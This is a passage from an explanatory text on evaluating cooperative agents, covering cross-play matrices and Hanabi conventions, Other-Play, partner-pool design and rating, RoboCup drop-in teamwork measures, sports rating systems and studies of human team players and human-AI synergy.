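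The 20 failed logs also make the checker look useless, because it missed the error in every one of them. The 80 errors it caught are in the logs of successful runs. To find out how good the checker is, the engineer has to read those logs too, or plant errors in reports and count how many the checker catches.

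## Cross-play, or testing an agent by changing its partners

Removal tests, Shapley values and methods of assigning blame all describe an agent within one team. Finding out how the agent would do in other teams requires testing it in some of them. The simplest such test is a partner swap, which changes one partner and keeps the agent and the task the same. Testing every pair in a group of agents produces a cross-play matrix, a table of the pairs' team scores.

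Here is a matrix for three agents that play a cooperative game with a maximum score of 25.

| | P | Q | R | Average with the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 24 | 4 | 14 | 9 |
| Q | 4 | 24 | 14 | 9 |
| R | 14 | 14 | 16 | 14 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right contains the self-play scores, which each agent gets when paired with a copy of itself. The other entries are cross-play scores. If the players have different roles or one moves first, each pair should play both ways round, and its score is the average of the two results.

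The self-play scores average 21.3 and the cross-play scores average 10.7. The self-play–cross-play gap, 10.7, is how much the average score drops when the agents play with unfamiliar partners. For individual agents, the gap is 15 for P and Q but only 2 for R. A small gap isn't a sign of quality by itself, since an agent that scores 3 with every partner has no gap.

Of the three agents, R has the worst self-play score but the best cross-play average, meaning it does best with unfamiliar partners. A buyer who saw only the self-play scores on the diagonal would reject it.

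But R's lead depends on which other agents are in the group. Suppose two copies of P join, perhaps because a company enters the same agent under three names. P's average with the others rises to (24 + 24 + 4 + 14)/4 = 16.5, while R's stays at 14 and Q's falls to 6.5. P now ranks first, although none of the three original agents has changed.

### Private conventions in Hanabi

P and Q do well with their own copies and badly with each other. This pattern is common among agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves, and researchers have studied it mostly in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players try to lay out the cards of each of five colors in order from 1 to 5, scoring a point for each card, up to 25. They can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint that points out all the cards of one color or number in a partner's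 hand.

Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi, too few to reveal both the color and the number of all 25 cards it needs. A strong team therefore has to make hints convey more than their literal meaning. For example, two agents might use a hint about blue cards as a signal to discard the oldest card. Red would work just as well, so chance decides which color they settle on during training. The signal then works perfectly between those two agents but can mislead any other partner.

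Bard and colleagues paired 11 agents that had all scored at least 20 in self-play. Their scores dropped sharply when they played with one another, and some agents scored almost nothing with any partner except a copy of themselves.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever, and they earn a point if they choose the same one. Nothing distinguishes the levers, so the strangers match one time in ten. Suppose one lever pays only 0.9. If both strangers choose at random among the other nine, they earn 0.11 on average. Choosing the 0.9 lever earns them 0.9, because a stranger who reasons the same way will choose it too. Two agents that train together would never settle on that lever, since they can agree on one that pays a full point.

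Other-Play is a training method that steers agents toward choices a stranger would also make. In Hanabi, it shuffles the color names separately for each player in every training game, so one player's blue may be the other's red. A code that depends on particular colors then fails during training, and the agents learn to do without it. However, a code that gives every color hint the same hidden meaning can still work despite the shuffling, and Hu and colleagues found one agent that used color hints this way.

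Twelve agents trained with an existing method, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. Adding Other-Play barely changed the self-play average, at 23.93, but raised the cross-play average to 15.32. Agents also trained to predict which of their cards were playable averaged 17.65 in cross-play without Other-Play and 22.07 with it.

Twenty people from a board game club then played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. Yet the self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with other agents trained the same way, not far below the Other-Play agents' average of 22.07. An agent can therefore score well with agents trained by its own method and still be a poor partner for people.

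### Seeds, implementations and training methods

In most cross-play tests, the agents are trained with the same method and differ mainly in their seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. A good result shows that the important conventions agents learn with this method don't depend on the seed.

The gap between seeds has narrowed a lot since 2020. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves, for a simple kind of policy, that a strong enough reward for acting unpredictably during training leads to the same joint policy from any starting point. Separately trained agents then play together as well as agents trained together. The method set a new record for cross-play between seeds in Hanabi.

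*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports results for Yokai, another cooperative card game. An ordinary learning method scored 7.5 in self-play and 1.6 in cross-play, while Other-Play scored 6.6 and 4.8. GPT-6 Astra scored 7.5 and 7.3, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.0 in both. These figures come from pairing separate runs of the same model or method, so they don't measure how well Astra would play with Fable.

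Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with an independently trained partner from the first encounter. As originally defined, the engineers on each side agree only on a training method, so their code would differ. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether such differences matter for Other-Play in Yokai. They made 22 implementations by changing details such as the type of neural network, its initial weights and how the learning rate changed over time. They trained each implementation with eight seeds, which produced 176 policies.

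Wolski and colleagues discarded the 11 implementations whose average self-play score was below 5. Among the remaining 11, the average cross-play score was 4.89 (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) between seeds of the same implementation and 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94) between different implementations. The true difference could be a few tenths of a point, but a large one is unlikely. This supports the usual practice of varying only the seed, at least for one training method in one game, with implementations all from the same research team.

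Discarding the weak implementations makes sense, because a low score from an agent that can barely play isn't evidence of clashing conventions. But the conclusion then applies only to the implementations that remain. Half failed before cross-play began, and an engineer working alone might well produce one of those. A self-play threshold can also remove the wrong agents. In the matrix above, a threshold of 20 would discard R, the best partner for a stranger.

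Wolski and colleagues also warn against treating the pairs in a matrix as independent evidence. Eight policies form 28 pairs, but each policy appears in seven of them, so one unusual training run affects a quarter of the scores. In one implementation, three of the eight policies were noticeably weak, and 18 of the 28 pairs (64%) included at least one of them.

Treating those 28 scores as independent makes the margin of error look smaller than it is. Wolski and colleagues instead calculate it from pairings that use each policy only once, so the scores are fewer but independent. This corrects the margin of error but not the average, because weak policies would on average take part in the same share of randomly chosen pairs. Finding out whether three weak policies out of eight is typical requires training more seeds.

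A much harder test is to pair agents from different training methods. *Any-Play* (Lucas and Allen, 2022) did this with 128 Hanabi agents from nine methods. One method, Off-Belief Learning, trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if they had been random, so it has no reason to look for private meanings in them. Separate training runs then arrive at the same policy. Off-Belief Learning agents averaged 24.2 with one another, the same as in self-play, but only 5.2 with agents from the other eight methods, the lowest average of the nine.

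A version of Lucas and Allen's own method had the highest average score with agents trained by other methods, at 14.2. The method trains an agent with a partner that switches among many distinct styles of play. Again, the best partner for unfamiliar agents looked weak in self-play, where its score of 22.5 was the second lowest.

These averages depend on which agents are in the collection. Of the 104 agents from earlier work, 74 used SAD in some form, and Lucas and Allen counted its variants as separate methods. They acknowledge that such a collection can favor one family, much as the copies favored P. The effect may have been small here, since plain SAD averaged only 7.3 even with so many of its variants in the collection.

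### Allowing for the partner's ability

A low cross-play score can also be due to the partner. If the highest possible score with a partner is 12, an agent that scores 12 has done as well as it could, but the same score is poor with a partner that makes 24 possible.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, allow for this by comparing the agent with a best response, which is the policy that gets the highest possible team score with a given partner. For agent i and partner j,

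best-response proximity = score(i, j) / score(best response to j, j)

Suppose the best possible score is 24 with P or Q as a partner and 16 with R. Then R's proximity is 14/24, or 0.58, with each partner. P's proximity is 4/24 with Q and 14/16 with R, which averages 0.52. R still leads P, but by much less than in the raw averages of 14 and 9, because P's score with R was close to the best possible.

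This calculation assumes that R's self-play score is the best anyone can get with R. If another agent could score 20 with R, P's average would fall to 0.43. Nobody knows the true best response in a complicated game, so Wang and colleagues approximate it by training an agent for each partner. If that agent scores lower than the true best response would, the ratio is too high, and the size of the error may differ between partners.

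They also designed a method for choosing the partners. To create candidates, they train agents with a reward for the team's result plus bonuses or penalties for particular events. In Overcooked, a video game in which cooks prepare meals together, this could produce one partner that tends to fetch plates and another that avoids it. They keep the reward for the team's result so that the partner doesn't sabotage the game.

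Partners that behave differently don't necessarily require different skills. Two cooks may use different routes around a kitchen and still need the same help. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the best responses to each partner instead of the partners themselves. They count how often various events occur when each best response plays, and search for a set of partners whose best responses have the most varied counts. They then add less-trained versions of the chosen partners to vary skill.

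To check the result, they ranked five training methods in two Overcooked kitchens using their partners, then compared the rankings with those from play with people. The rank correlations were 0.90 and 1.00. With partners trained to imitate people, they were 0.90 and 0.60, and with ordinary self-play partners they were 0.70 and 0.10. With only five methods, swapping two neighbors in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.90. Still, the difference in the second kitchen is large enough to suggest that the self-play partners were a bad choice there.

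The results also depended on the kitchen layout. In two commonly used layouts, the methods scored nearly the same, and even agents trained only by self-play did well. The differences grew when Wang and colleagues made the cooks pass ingredients in both directions or gave them several recipes. A high cross-play score on an easy task may show only that the task needed little coordination.

#### Agents that learn about their partners

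An agent that starts badly with a stranger may improve after a few games. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, measure this with adaptation regret, the total number of points an agent loses while it gets used to a partner. Over T games,

regret(i, j) = T × C_j − the sum of agent i's expected scores with partner j

where C_j is an upper limit for partner j, such as the score of its best response or the highest score in the game.

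Suppose the limit is 24. One agent scores 4, 12 and 20 in its first three games and 24 in every game after that. Another always scores 16. After four games, the first agent's regret is 20 + 12 + 4 + 0 = 36 and the second's is 4 × 8 = 32. After six games, the first agent's regret is still 36, but the second's is 48. The second agent is better for a short job and the first for a longer one, so a regret score means little without the number of games.

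Average regret ranks agents in the same order as total score when they all play the same partners for the same number of games. The best possible score with a given partner is the same for every agent under test, so it cancels when we compare two agents' regret. Regret therefore corrects for the partner's ability less than it seems to. Dividing by the best response's score, as in best-response proximity, changes how much each partner counts and can change the ranking.

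In Nekoei and colleagues' experiments, Hanabi agents needed millions of games of further training to adapt to partners trained with other methods. Agents trained with Off-Belief Learning usually adapted no faster than agents trained with a basic method that treats the partner as part of the environment, although they reached a higher score in the end. These results don't apply directly to a language model that adjusts to a partner during a conversation without retraining.

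### Held-out partners and human stand-ins

A cross-play test is unfair if some agents have practiced with the test partners and others haven't. Many researchers therefore use a held-out pool of partners that no agent under test has trained with. For example, *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses 12 partners selected from 24 or 60 candidates, depending on the game. The agent plays five games with each partner in each of the two roles, or 120 games in total.

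Keeping the individual test partners secret isn't always enough. If they come from the same training method as the practice partners, an agent can do well by learning the habits that method produces. Wang and colleagues make this criticism of pools of self-play agents.

When a larger team combines the agent under test with two different strangers, it may fail because the strangers clash with each other. Bard and colleagues recommend filling all the other positions with copies of one partner, so that the agent under test is the only newcomer. This makes a failure easier to interpret, but it doesn't test the agent in the mixed teams it may later have to join.

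People are the most relevant test partners for an agent that will work with people, but tests with them are slow, expensive and hard to repeat. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built artificial stand-ins for human players from the records of 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games of Hanabi played on a website.

Dizdarević and colleagues first trained networks to predict a human player's next move. These imitators played badly in situations unlike those in their training data, and in three-player self-play they scored zero in about 66% to 76% of games. The researchers then trained them further through self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the human-like policy. The share of zero scores fell below 0.4%.

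The two-player stand-ins chose the same move as the human player 63% of the time, slightly less often than the imitators did. They also gave hints at about the same rate as people. This is fairly good evidence that they play like humans, although Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that only games with real people can settle the question. The stand-ins represent a particular group of people, because all the recorded games followed conventions that the website's players had worked out among themselves and that a casual player might not know.

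Dizdarević and colleagues keep the stand-ins on their own server so that entrants can't train on the test partners. Each entrant registers in advance and gets one evaluation of 1,000 games. Entrants can train on 3,079 published human games but never see the other human games.

An Off-Belief Learning agent had the highest two-player average on the first leaderboard, although it trained without human data. Together with Lucas and Allen's results, this shows how much an agent's score depends on its partners.

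| Partners | Average score of Off-Belief Learning |
|---|---|
| Copies of the agent | 24.2 |
| Separately trained agents from the same method | 24.2 |
| Agents from eight other methods | 5.2 |
| Human stand-ins | 21.0 |

The score with human stand-ins comes from a slightly different version of the method, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of almost 16 points. Off-Belief Learning looked like the worst partner of the nine methods when paired with Lucas and Allen's agents, but the best of those tested when paired with the stand-ins.

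Human partners also differ from one another. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two AI agents did better overall than human experts when paired with a range of unfamiliar Hanabi players. But when the partners were also experts, the human experts did clearly better than the agents. The groups were small, so the exact differences are uncertain. Even so, a buyer whose staff are all experts may need a more specific description than "works well with people".

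*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) points out that researchers seldom check whether agents rank the same with human partners as with artificial ones. It describes a planned study in which 100 people will play a game alone and with each of four types of agent. The analysis will compare the agents within each person's results, so an agent won't look good merely because its partners were skilled.

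### Who chooses the partner pool

In the matrix, the company behind P moved its agent from last place to first by adding two copies of it. The same thing can happen without cheating, because many of the agents in a pool can come from one popular training method or base model, and they may all behave alike.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) argues that adding redundant copies of an agent or a task should not change a rating. A plain average fails this requirement. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rating that meets it, including in games where the players cooperate. The method finds the most stable arrangement of play, the one that players would lose most by abandoning. It then rates each agent by how much a player would gain or lose by switching to that agent while everyone else kept to the arrangement.

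In the example, the most stable arrangement is for both players to use P half the time and Q the other half, always matching, for a score of 24. A player who always used P instead would score 24 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 14. A player who always used Q or R would also average 14. All three agents therefore get a rating of −10, no matter how many copies of P there are.

The copies no longer affect the ratings, but R has lost its lead. The method in effect sets its own partner pool, half P and half Q, and the three agents are equally good in that pool. This is a sensible way to rate agents if nobody knows which partners they will meet, but it doesn't show which agent would do best in a particular workplace.

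Copies can also show how common a partner is. If most of the agents a buyer will encounter are P, then P should count for more than one entry. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) raises the same objection about tasks, because a rating that ignores copies leaves no way to give important tasks extra weight.

If 60% of the buyer's future partners are P and the rest are split evenly between Q and R, P averages 0.6 × 24 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 14 = 18 and R averages 14.4. If the three are equally common, P averages 14 and R averages 14.7. Each ranking is correct for a buyer with that mix of partners, so a buyer that can predict its mix should use those proportions in the average.

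A developer is in a worse position to choose partners, because it knows which ones suit its agent. An independent evaluator can avoid this conflict of interest but may not know where the agent will be used. For a public ranking, a reasonable compromise is for the evaluator to publish the rules for selecting partners, fix the pool before seeing any results, and keep the partners hidden. Buyers with unusual needs could then reweight the results.

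Nekoei and colleagues suggest checking that the partners in a pool are both strong and diverse. Partners are strong if each can reach a high score with at least one other agent, and diverse if they score badly with one another. For Hanabi, diversity is 1 − (average cross-play score / 25). It is 0.57 for P, Q and R and falls to 0.44 when the two copies of P are added, so the diversity check would have revealed the problem.

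But a high diversity score doesn't make a pool neutral. Nekoei and colleagues compared three pools of five partners, with diversity scores of 0.48, 0.62 and 0.78. Off-Belief Learning started well behind the basic method in the first two pools but level with it in the third. The third pool, the most diverse, also had two Off-Belief Learning partners, while the others had one each. Diversity can also come from strange conventions that no real partner would use.

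### The average, the worst partner or the whole matrix

An average is useful if the pool resembles the partners the agent will meet and if a good result with one can make up for a bad result with another. But agents with similar averages can have very different patterns of results. On Dizdarević and colleagues' two-player leaderboard, an agent trained with a varied population of partners had a mean score of 14.01 and a median of 16, while an Other-Play agent had a mean of 13.91 and a median of 19. The Other-Play agent did better in a typical game, but a larger number of very bad games must have pulled its mean down.

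A single partner can also have a large effect. When Hu and colleagues removed the worst of their 12 SAD agents trained with Other-Play, the group's average cross-play score rose from 15.32 to 18.28. The first average alone might make the whole group seem mediocre.

Wang and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores, and recommend also reporting a confidence interval and the range of that middle half. Using the interquartile mean makes the result less sensitive to odd partners, but it leaves out the worst quarter of the scores, which a hospital or an airline might care about most.

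The worst score is a better guide when one failed partnership could do serious harm. In the matrix, it is 4 for P and Q and 14 for R, and adding copies of P doesn't change any of these numbers. But one broken partner in the pool could reduce every agent's worst score to zero and make them all look equally bad. The lowest score may also be partly bad luck, so an evaluator should rerun that pairing before relying on the score.

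Publishing the whole matrix lets readers choose their own weights and see which partners the agent scores poorly with. Running every pairing is practical for card games played by small programs. Lucas and Allen tested 16,384 ordered pairings with 2,500 games each, almost 41 million games in total. For language model agents that take an hour over a task, a matrix of that size would usually be far too expensive.

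A buyer interested in one agent needs only that agent's row, which takes 12 pairings for a pool of 12 partners. The row shows where the agent does badly, but not whether another agent would have done better there. Running one or two rival agents with the same 12 partners would help answer that, with far fewer pairings than the whole matrix requires. Keeping results with artificial partners separate from those with people, as *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) does, would also help, because a single average would hide a case like that of Off-Belief Learning.

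## Separating skill from teamwork in ad hoc teams

An agent can do well with unfamiliar partners because it is good at the task or good at working with others. A fast soccer robot may help every team it joins, even if it keeps getting in its teammates' way. Cross-play scores combine the two abilities, so a developer can't tell from a low score which one to improve.

Research on ad hoc teamwork has tried to measure skill and teamwork separately. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) defined the problem as building an agent that can work efficiently and reliably with teammates it has never met, on tasks they can all contribute to. Their example is a group of strangers who rush to help an injured cyclist. Someone trained in first aid should examine the cyclist, unless one of the others is a doctor. Each helper's best action therefore depends on what the others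 can do, which they have to work out on the spot.

Mirsky and colleagues list the assumptions that later work has shared. The agent has had no chance to train with its teammates or agree on roles, and it can't change their policies. It can influence their actions only in ways those policies already allow.

### Two agents in the same teams

Stone and colleagues also proposed a procedure for comparing two agents:

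1. Pick a task at random.
2. Draw a team from the partner pool that can be expected to reach a minimum score on the task.
3. Remove one member at random.
4. Put the first agent in the empty place, run the task and record the score. Then do the same with the second agent.
5. Repeat many times and add up each agent's scores.

The agent with the higher total is the better ad hoc team player for that pool and those tasks. Both agents get the same partners and tasks, so neither gains from an easier draw. The minimum score in step 2 excludes hopeless teams. Since the original team could reach that score, at least one agent could have filled the place successfully.

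Comparing two agents' total scores with the same partners is a replacement test in which each agent is the other's baseline. It shows a buyer which agent helps its teams more, and the buyer may not care why. But the difference between the totals reflects both skill and teamwork. If the first agent scores 640 over 100 rounds and the second scores 600, the first may simply be faster rather than better at teamwork.

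### Pick-up games for robots

Stone and colleagues suggested testing such agents at RoboCup, an annual robot soccer competition. In 2013 RoboCup began holding "drop-in player" challenges, where each entrant supplies a robot that plays with unfamiliar teammates. *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition* (Genter, Laue and Stone, 2016) describes the first three years of these challenges in a league where every entrant uses the same model of robot. They included 38 games and 56 entries from 30 organizations.

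In the first two years, each robot's score included the average number of goals by which its teams won or lost, called its average goal difference. Every robot on a team received the same goal difference for a game, even if it never came onto the field. In 2014, UTH-CAR's robot was inactive or absent for most of its games, yet its average goal difference of −0.50 was better than that of five other entrants.

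Human judges therefore scored teamwork as well. In 2014 a robot could earn up to four points for a sensible pass and lost two for pushing a teammate. The judges' ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with the goal-difference ranking in 2013, with only six robots, and 0.36 in 2014. Genter and colleagues take the weaker correlation as a sign that the judges were measuring something different. The drop could also be noise, since organizers scheduled each robot for only six games in 2014 and the judges were often confused about when to award points.

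Such results are hard to interpret. In 2014, for example, the judges gave the robot from the Australian team rUNSWift the second-highest teamwork score of 23 robots, but its average goal difference was slightly negative. It may have been a good teammate with weak partners, or the judges may have overrated it, and six games are too few to tell which.

In *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges*, MacAlpine and Stone (2017) report that across several RoboCup leagues, results in the drop-in challenges correlate highly with results in the main competition, where each organization fields a full team. They suspect that individual skill largely decides the drop-in results. Figures from Genter and colleagues support this less clearly, with a rank correlation of 0.73 in 2013 but only 0.30 in 2014 and 0.36 in 2015, when many more robots took part. Each robot played so few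 games that luck would have weakened any real connection.

After the 2014 and 2015 challenges, the five best drop-in robots formed a team and played the winner of the main competition. They lost 4–2 the first year and 5–0 the second, when several went for the ball at the same time. Genter and colleagues suggest that the robots had been programmed to guard against unreliable teammates and couldn't adjust to good ones.

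### Subtracting skill

MacAlpine and Stone used simulated robots, which can play thousands of games. They estimated each agent's skill from games between teams of identical agents, where nobody has an unfamiliar teammate. The relative skill of agents a and b is the average number of goals by which a team of a's beats a team of b's. In a challenge with N agents and K players per team,

skill(a) = [the sum of a's relative skill against every other agent] / [K × (N − 1)]

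Dividing by N − 1 gives the average over opponents. Dividing by K reflects the fact that a is only one of K players in a mixed team. The other players' relative skills cancel out over all possible line-ups, because each of them is as often an opponent of any given agent as the reverse. The agent's teamwork score is what remains of its mixed-team result:

teamwork(a) = average goal difference in mixed teams − skill(a)

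To test this, MacAlpine and Stone built ten agents, with a normal and an obstructive version at each of five walking speeds from 60% to 100% of the maximum. The normal version goes to the ball only if it is the closest player on its team, and otherwise waits two meters behind the ball. The obstructive version goes to the ball even if an unfamiliar teammate is closer or already there. It doesn't obstruct its own copies, so at each speed the two versions play identically in teams of copies and have the same skill.

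The fastest agents beat agents at the four slower speeds by 0.24, 0.78, 1.36 and 1.73 goals. Each of the fastest agents has nine rivals, two at each slower speed and one equally fast rival that counts as 0. These nine margins add up to 8.22, so the skill is 8.22/(5 × 9) = 0.183 goals per game.

There are 126 ways to split ten agents into two teams of five. MacAlpine and Stone ran each split ten times, for 1,260 games.

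| Speed | Skill | Mixed-team result, normal | Mixed-team result, obstructive | Teamwork, normal | Teamwork, obstructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.183 | 0.204 | 0.109 | 0.021 | −0.074 |
| 90% | 0.110 | 0.123 | −0.018 | 0.013 | −0.128 |
| 80% | 0.000 | 0.087 | −0.101 | 0.087 | −0.101 |
| 70% | −0.118 | 0.017 | −0.169 | 0.135 | −0.051 |
| 60% | −0.174 | −0.055 | −0.196 | 0.119 | −0.022 |

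All five obstructive agents ranked below all five normal agents on teamwork, but the fastest obstructive agent would have come third on the mixed-team results alone.

The result is most convincing for agents of the same speed. Their skill is equal, so it cancels out, and the obstructive version did worse by 0.095 to 0.188 goals. Across different speeds, the lowest teamwork score of a normal agent is only 0.035 above the highest score of an obstructive one, and some mixed-team averages changed by up to 0.05 when MacAlpine and Stone recalculated them from half the games. The perfect separation between normal and obstructive agents may therefore be partly due to luck.

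Another weakness of the skill estimate, which MacAlpine and Stone acknowledge, is that a team of copies may win because its members coordinate well with one another. The method would count private conventions like those in Hanabi as skill and then give the agent a low teamwork score. That score is a fair warning to a buyer, but a developer might wrongly conclude that the agent plays well and only needs to work better with its partners.

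### Weak agents that look like good teammates

Another flaw in the table is that slower normal agents tend to have higher teamwork scores, although all five normal agents follow the same rules. The effect grew when MacAlpine and Stone widened the range of speeds to between 40% and 100%. An obstructive agent at half speed then had a teamwork score of −0.004, higher than the scores of three normal agents.

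They next tested the programs of ten entrants in RoboCup's 2015 simulation challenge, together with five normal agents of their own. The slowest, Agent30, could walk at only 30% of the maximum speed. Its skill was −1.456, but its mixed teams lost by only about 0.437 goals on average. Its teamwork score was therefore

−0.437 − (−1.456) = +1.019

This was the highest of the 15 agents. The skill formula assumes that one very slow robot reduces the performance of a team of five by a fifth as much as five such robots would. The actual reduction was much smaller, probably because the robot's partners did most of its work.

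MacAlpine and Stone correct for this with reference agents that differ in skill but are known to have the same teamwork. For each reference agent, they find the offset that brings its teamwork score to zero. They plot these offsets against skill and draw a curve through them. Any other agent's score is then adjusted by the curve's offset for its skill level. In effect, the corrected score compares an agent with an equally skilled reference agent. In the test with the wider range of speeds, the correction lowered the obstructive half-speed agent's score from −0.004 to −0.125 and put all the obstructive agents below all the normal ones.

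The correction depends on having enough suitable reference agents. In the test with the 2015 entrants, the two weakest reference agents had skills of −1.456 and −0.278. Four entrants fell between them, where only the shape of the curve determined the offset. One of these, HfutEngine3D, had a skill of −1.124 and got an offset of −1.100. This was a larger correction than the −1.019 for Agent30, which was weaker and should have needed more. HfutEngine3D's teamwork score fell from 0.654 to −0.446, eighth among the ten entrants. A straight line between neighboring reference agents would have given it a score of about −0.12 and fifth place.

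The winner, UTAustinVilla, comes from MacAlpine and Stone's own university. Its corrected score of 0.375 is more reliable because a straight line gives almost the same figure. Its program is designed to avoid running into teammates.

Language models have no setting as convenient as walking speed for varying skill separately from teamwork. A smaller model from the same family may solve fewer problems, but it may also misread its partners' messages more often. An evaluator could withhold a tool or limit the agent's steps, but either change might also affect how the agent cooperates.

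### Predicting games that nobody played

An agent's mixed-team result should be an average over every possible line-up, since a few lucky draws of partners could otherwise raise it. With 15 agents and five players on each side, there are 378,378 possible line-ups. MacAlpine and Stone played 1,000 games, covering less than 0.3% of them, and used a regression to predict the rest. A regression finds the coefficients that best reproduce the observed scores. Theirs has

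- a strength for each agent
- a teammate coefficient for each pair of agents, which applies when they are on the same team
- an opponent coefficient for each pair, which applies when they are on opposite teams

To predict the goal difference, the model adds up one team's strengths and teammate coefficients, subtracts the other team's, and adds the opponent coefficient for every pair of agents who face each other. A teammate coefficient is an interaction effect between two agents, and the model has no coefficients for larger groups, so it would miss a problem that arises only when three particular agents play together. The model needs N² coefficients for N agents, or 225 for 15.

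To check the method, MacAlpine and Stone used half the line-ups from the ten-agent test to predict the others. With these predictions, the mean squared error of the agents' averages was half that of averages taken directly from the same games. In the test with the wider range of speeds, the error was about 70% lower.

However, these tests can't show that the pair coefficients are useful, because all ten agents played in every game. Suppose that A and B are worth 2 extra goals when they play together. A team gains 2 goals if it has both, loses 2 if it faces both, and is unaffected if they are on opposite sides. Adding 1 goal to each agent's individual strength has the same effect in all three cases. The same reasoning applies to opponent coefficients, so the improvement must have come from the individual strengths.

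With 15 agents, five sit out each game, so the regression can compare A's results with and without B on the field. On average, a pair of agents played on the same team in about 190 of the 1,000 games. The predictions changed the agents' average results by at most 0.073 goals here, perhaps because the schedule already balanced partners and opponents. The schedule gave priority to agents that had played fewer games and had met fewer of the others.

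### One rating per player

Rating systems for games and sports also have to work out individual ability from team results, but they usually produce a single number for each player. In *TrueSkill*, Herbrich, Minka and Graepel describe the system Microsoft built to match players in online games. It estimates each player's skill and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. It treats a team's performance as the sum of its members' performances, each of which varies randomly around the player's skill. When a team wins, its members' estimates rise, most of all for the players whose skill is least certain.

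Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo, the chess rating system, on games of Halo 2. In games between teams of four, TrueSkill was worse than Elo at picking out the evenly matched games that ended in draws. They suspect that adding up the players' skills was a mistake there, since most of these games were capture-the-flag. But TrueSkill did better than Elo in another test on the same type of game, where each system predicted the results of the games that the other rated closest.

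A similar measure in basketball, plus-minus, is the number of points by which a player's team outscores its opponents while that player is on the court. *Estimating an NBA player's impact on his team's chances of winning* (2016) notes that this depends on the player's teammates and opponents, whose quality can vary greatly. Adjusted plus-minus, introduced in 2004, uses a regression to account for teammates and opponents. Analysts divide each game into stretches without substitutions, record the players on the court and the scoring margin per 100 possessions for each stretch, and estimate each player's effect on the margin.

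If two players always play together and have a joint effect of +6, we can't tell from the games whether their individual effects are 6 and 0 or 3 and 3. The same is true of any pair that always works together. Sill, in *Improved NBA Adjusted +/- Using Regularization and Out-of-Sample Testing*, combined the game data with prior beliefs about reasonable values and nearly doubled the accuracy of predictions for future games. Such a method would split the +6 about evenly because of the prior beliefs, not because of evidence from the games.

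Adjusted plus-minus reflects some teamwork, because a player whose passing helps everyone will raise the margin in many line-ups and get a higher rating. But the rating doesn't distinguish that player from a good shooter, and it leaves out the effects of particular combinations. *Lineup Regularized Adjusted Plus-Minus (L-RAPM)* (Petridis and Pelechrinis, 2026) rates whole line-ups instead. This captures the combinations, but frequent substitutions leave very little data on each line-up.

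MacAlpine and Stone's method for separating a player's skill from teamwork requires a team made up of copies of that player. Basketball players and other people can't be copied, so researchers need another way to measure their skill.

### People in randomly assigned teams

In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) measured individual skill by having participants first work alone on three kinds of problem: memorizing material, finding the maximum of an unknown function, and recognizing patterns in shapes. Participants then came to a laboratory, where the researchers randomly assigned them to groups of three that worked on similar problems. Most people worked in four different groups. The analysis covered 255 people and 343 groups.

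Weidmann and Deming predicted each group's result from its members' individual scores and recorded how far the group exceeded or fell short of the prediction. A person's "team player index" is the average of these differences across their groups. If someone's four groups differ from their predictions by +0.3, −0.1, +0.2 and +0.2 standard deviations, the index is 0.15. A grandmaster who joins a chess team isn't necessarily a team player by this definition, because the prediction already accounts for their skill.

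The method depends on repeatedly assigning people to groups at random. When a single group does unexpectedly well, the result doesn't show which member was responsible. If people chose their own groups, good teammates might seek one another out, and each would get credit for the others' help.

A person one standard deviation higher on the underlying trait raised a group's performance by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65% of the effect of individual skill at the task. An effect this large would arise by chance about 2.6% of the time. The index also correlated with scores on a test of recognizing emotions from photographs of eyes (0.16) but not with IQ (0.05).

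The evidence from a new task was weaker. Groups with a higher average index did somewhat better at breaking a code, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Groups with at least one very good team player did clearly better, but that comparison wasn't planned in advance.

The method is better at showing that team players exist than at identifying them. Weidmann and Deming acknowledge that each person's index is rather noisy because it is based on four groups. Assigning each participant to more groups would reduce the noise, and this is easier to do with software agents than with people. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2024) have since applied repeated random assignment to managers.

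### Solo ability and ability with an AI partner

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, studied teams of one person and one language model, using 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The participants answered some questions alone and others in conversation with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, both much weaker than current models. Their statistical model accounts for the difficulty of each question and estimates two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with an AI. It predicted answers not used to fit it more accurately than a model with one ability per person.

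Solo ability and ability with an AI had a correlation of 0.34. Among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three, the correlation was 0.64. The second figure is probably more accurate, because six questions measure solo ability better. It means that solo ability accounts for about 41% of the variation in ability with an AI, leaving more than half unexplained. Three questions are too few to measure any one person's ability well, so Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about individuals.

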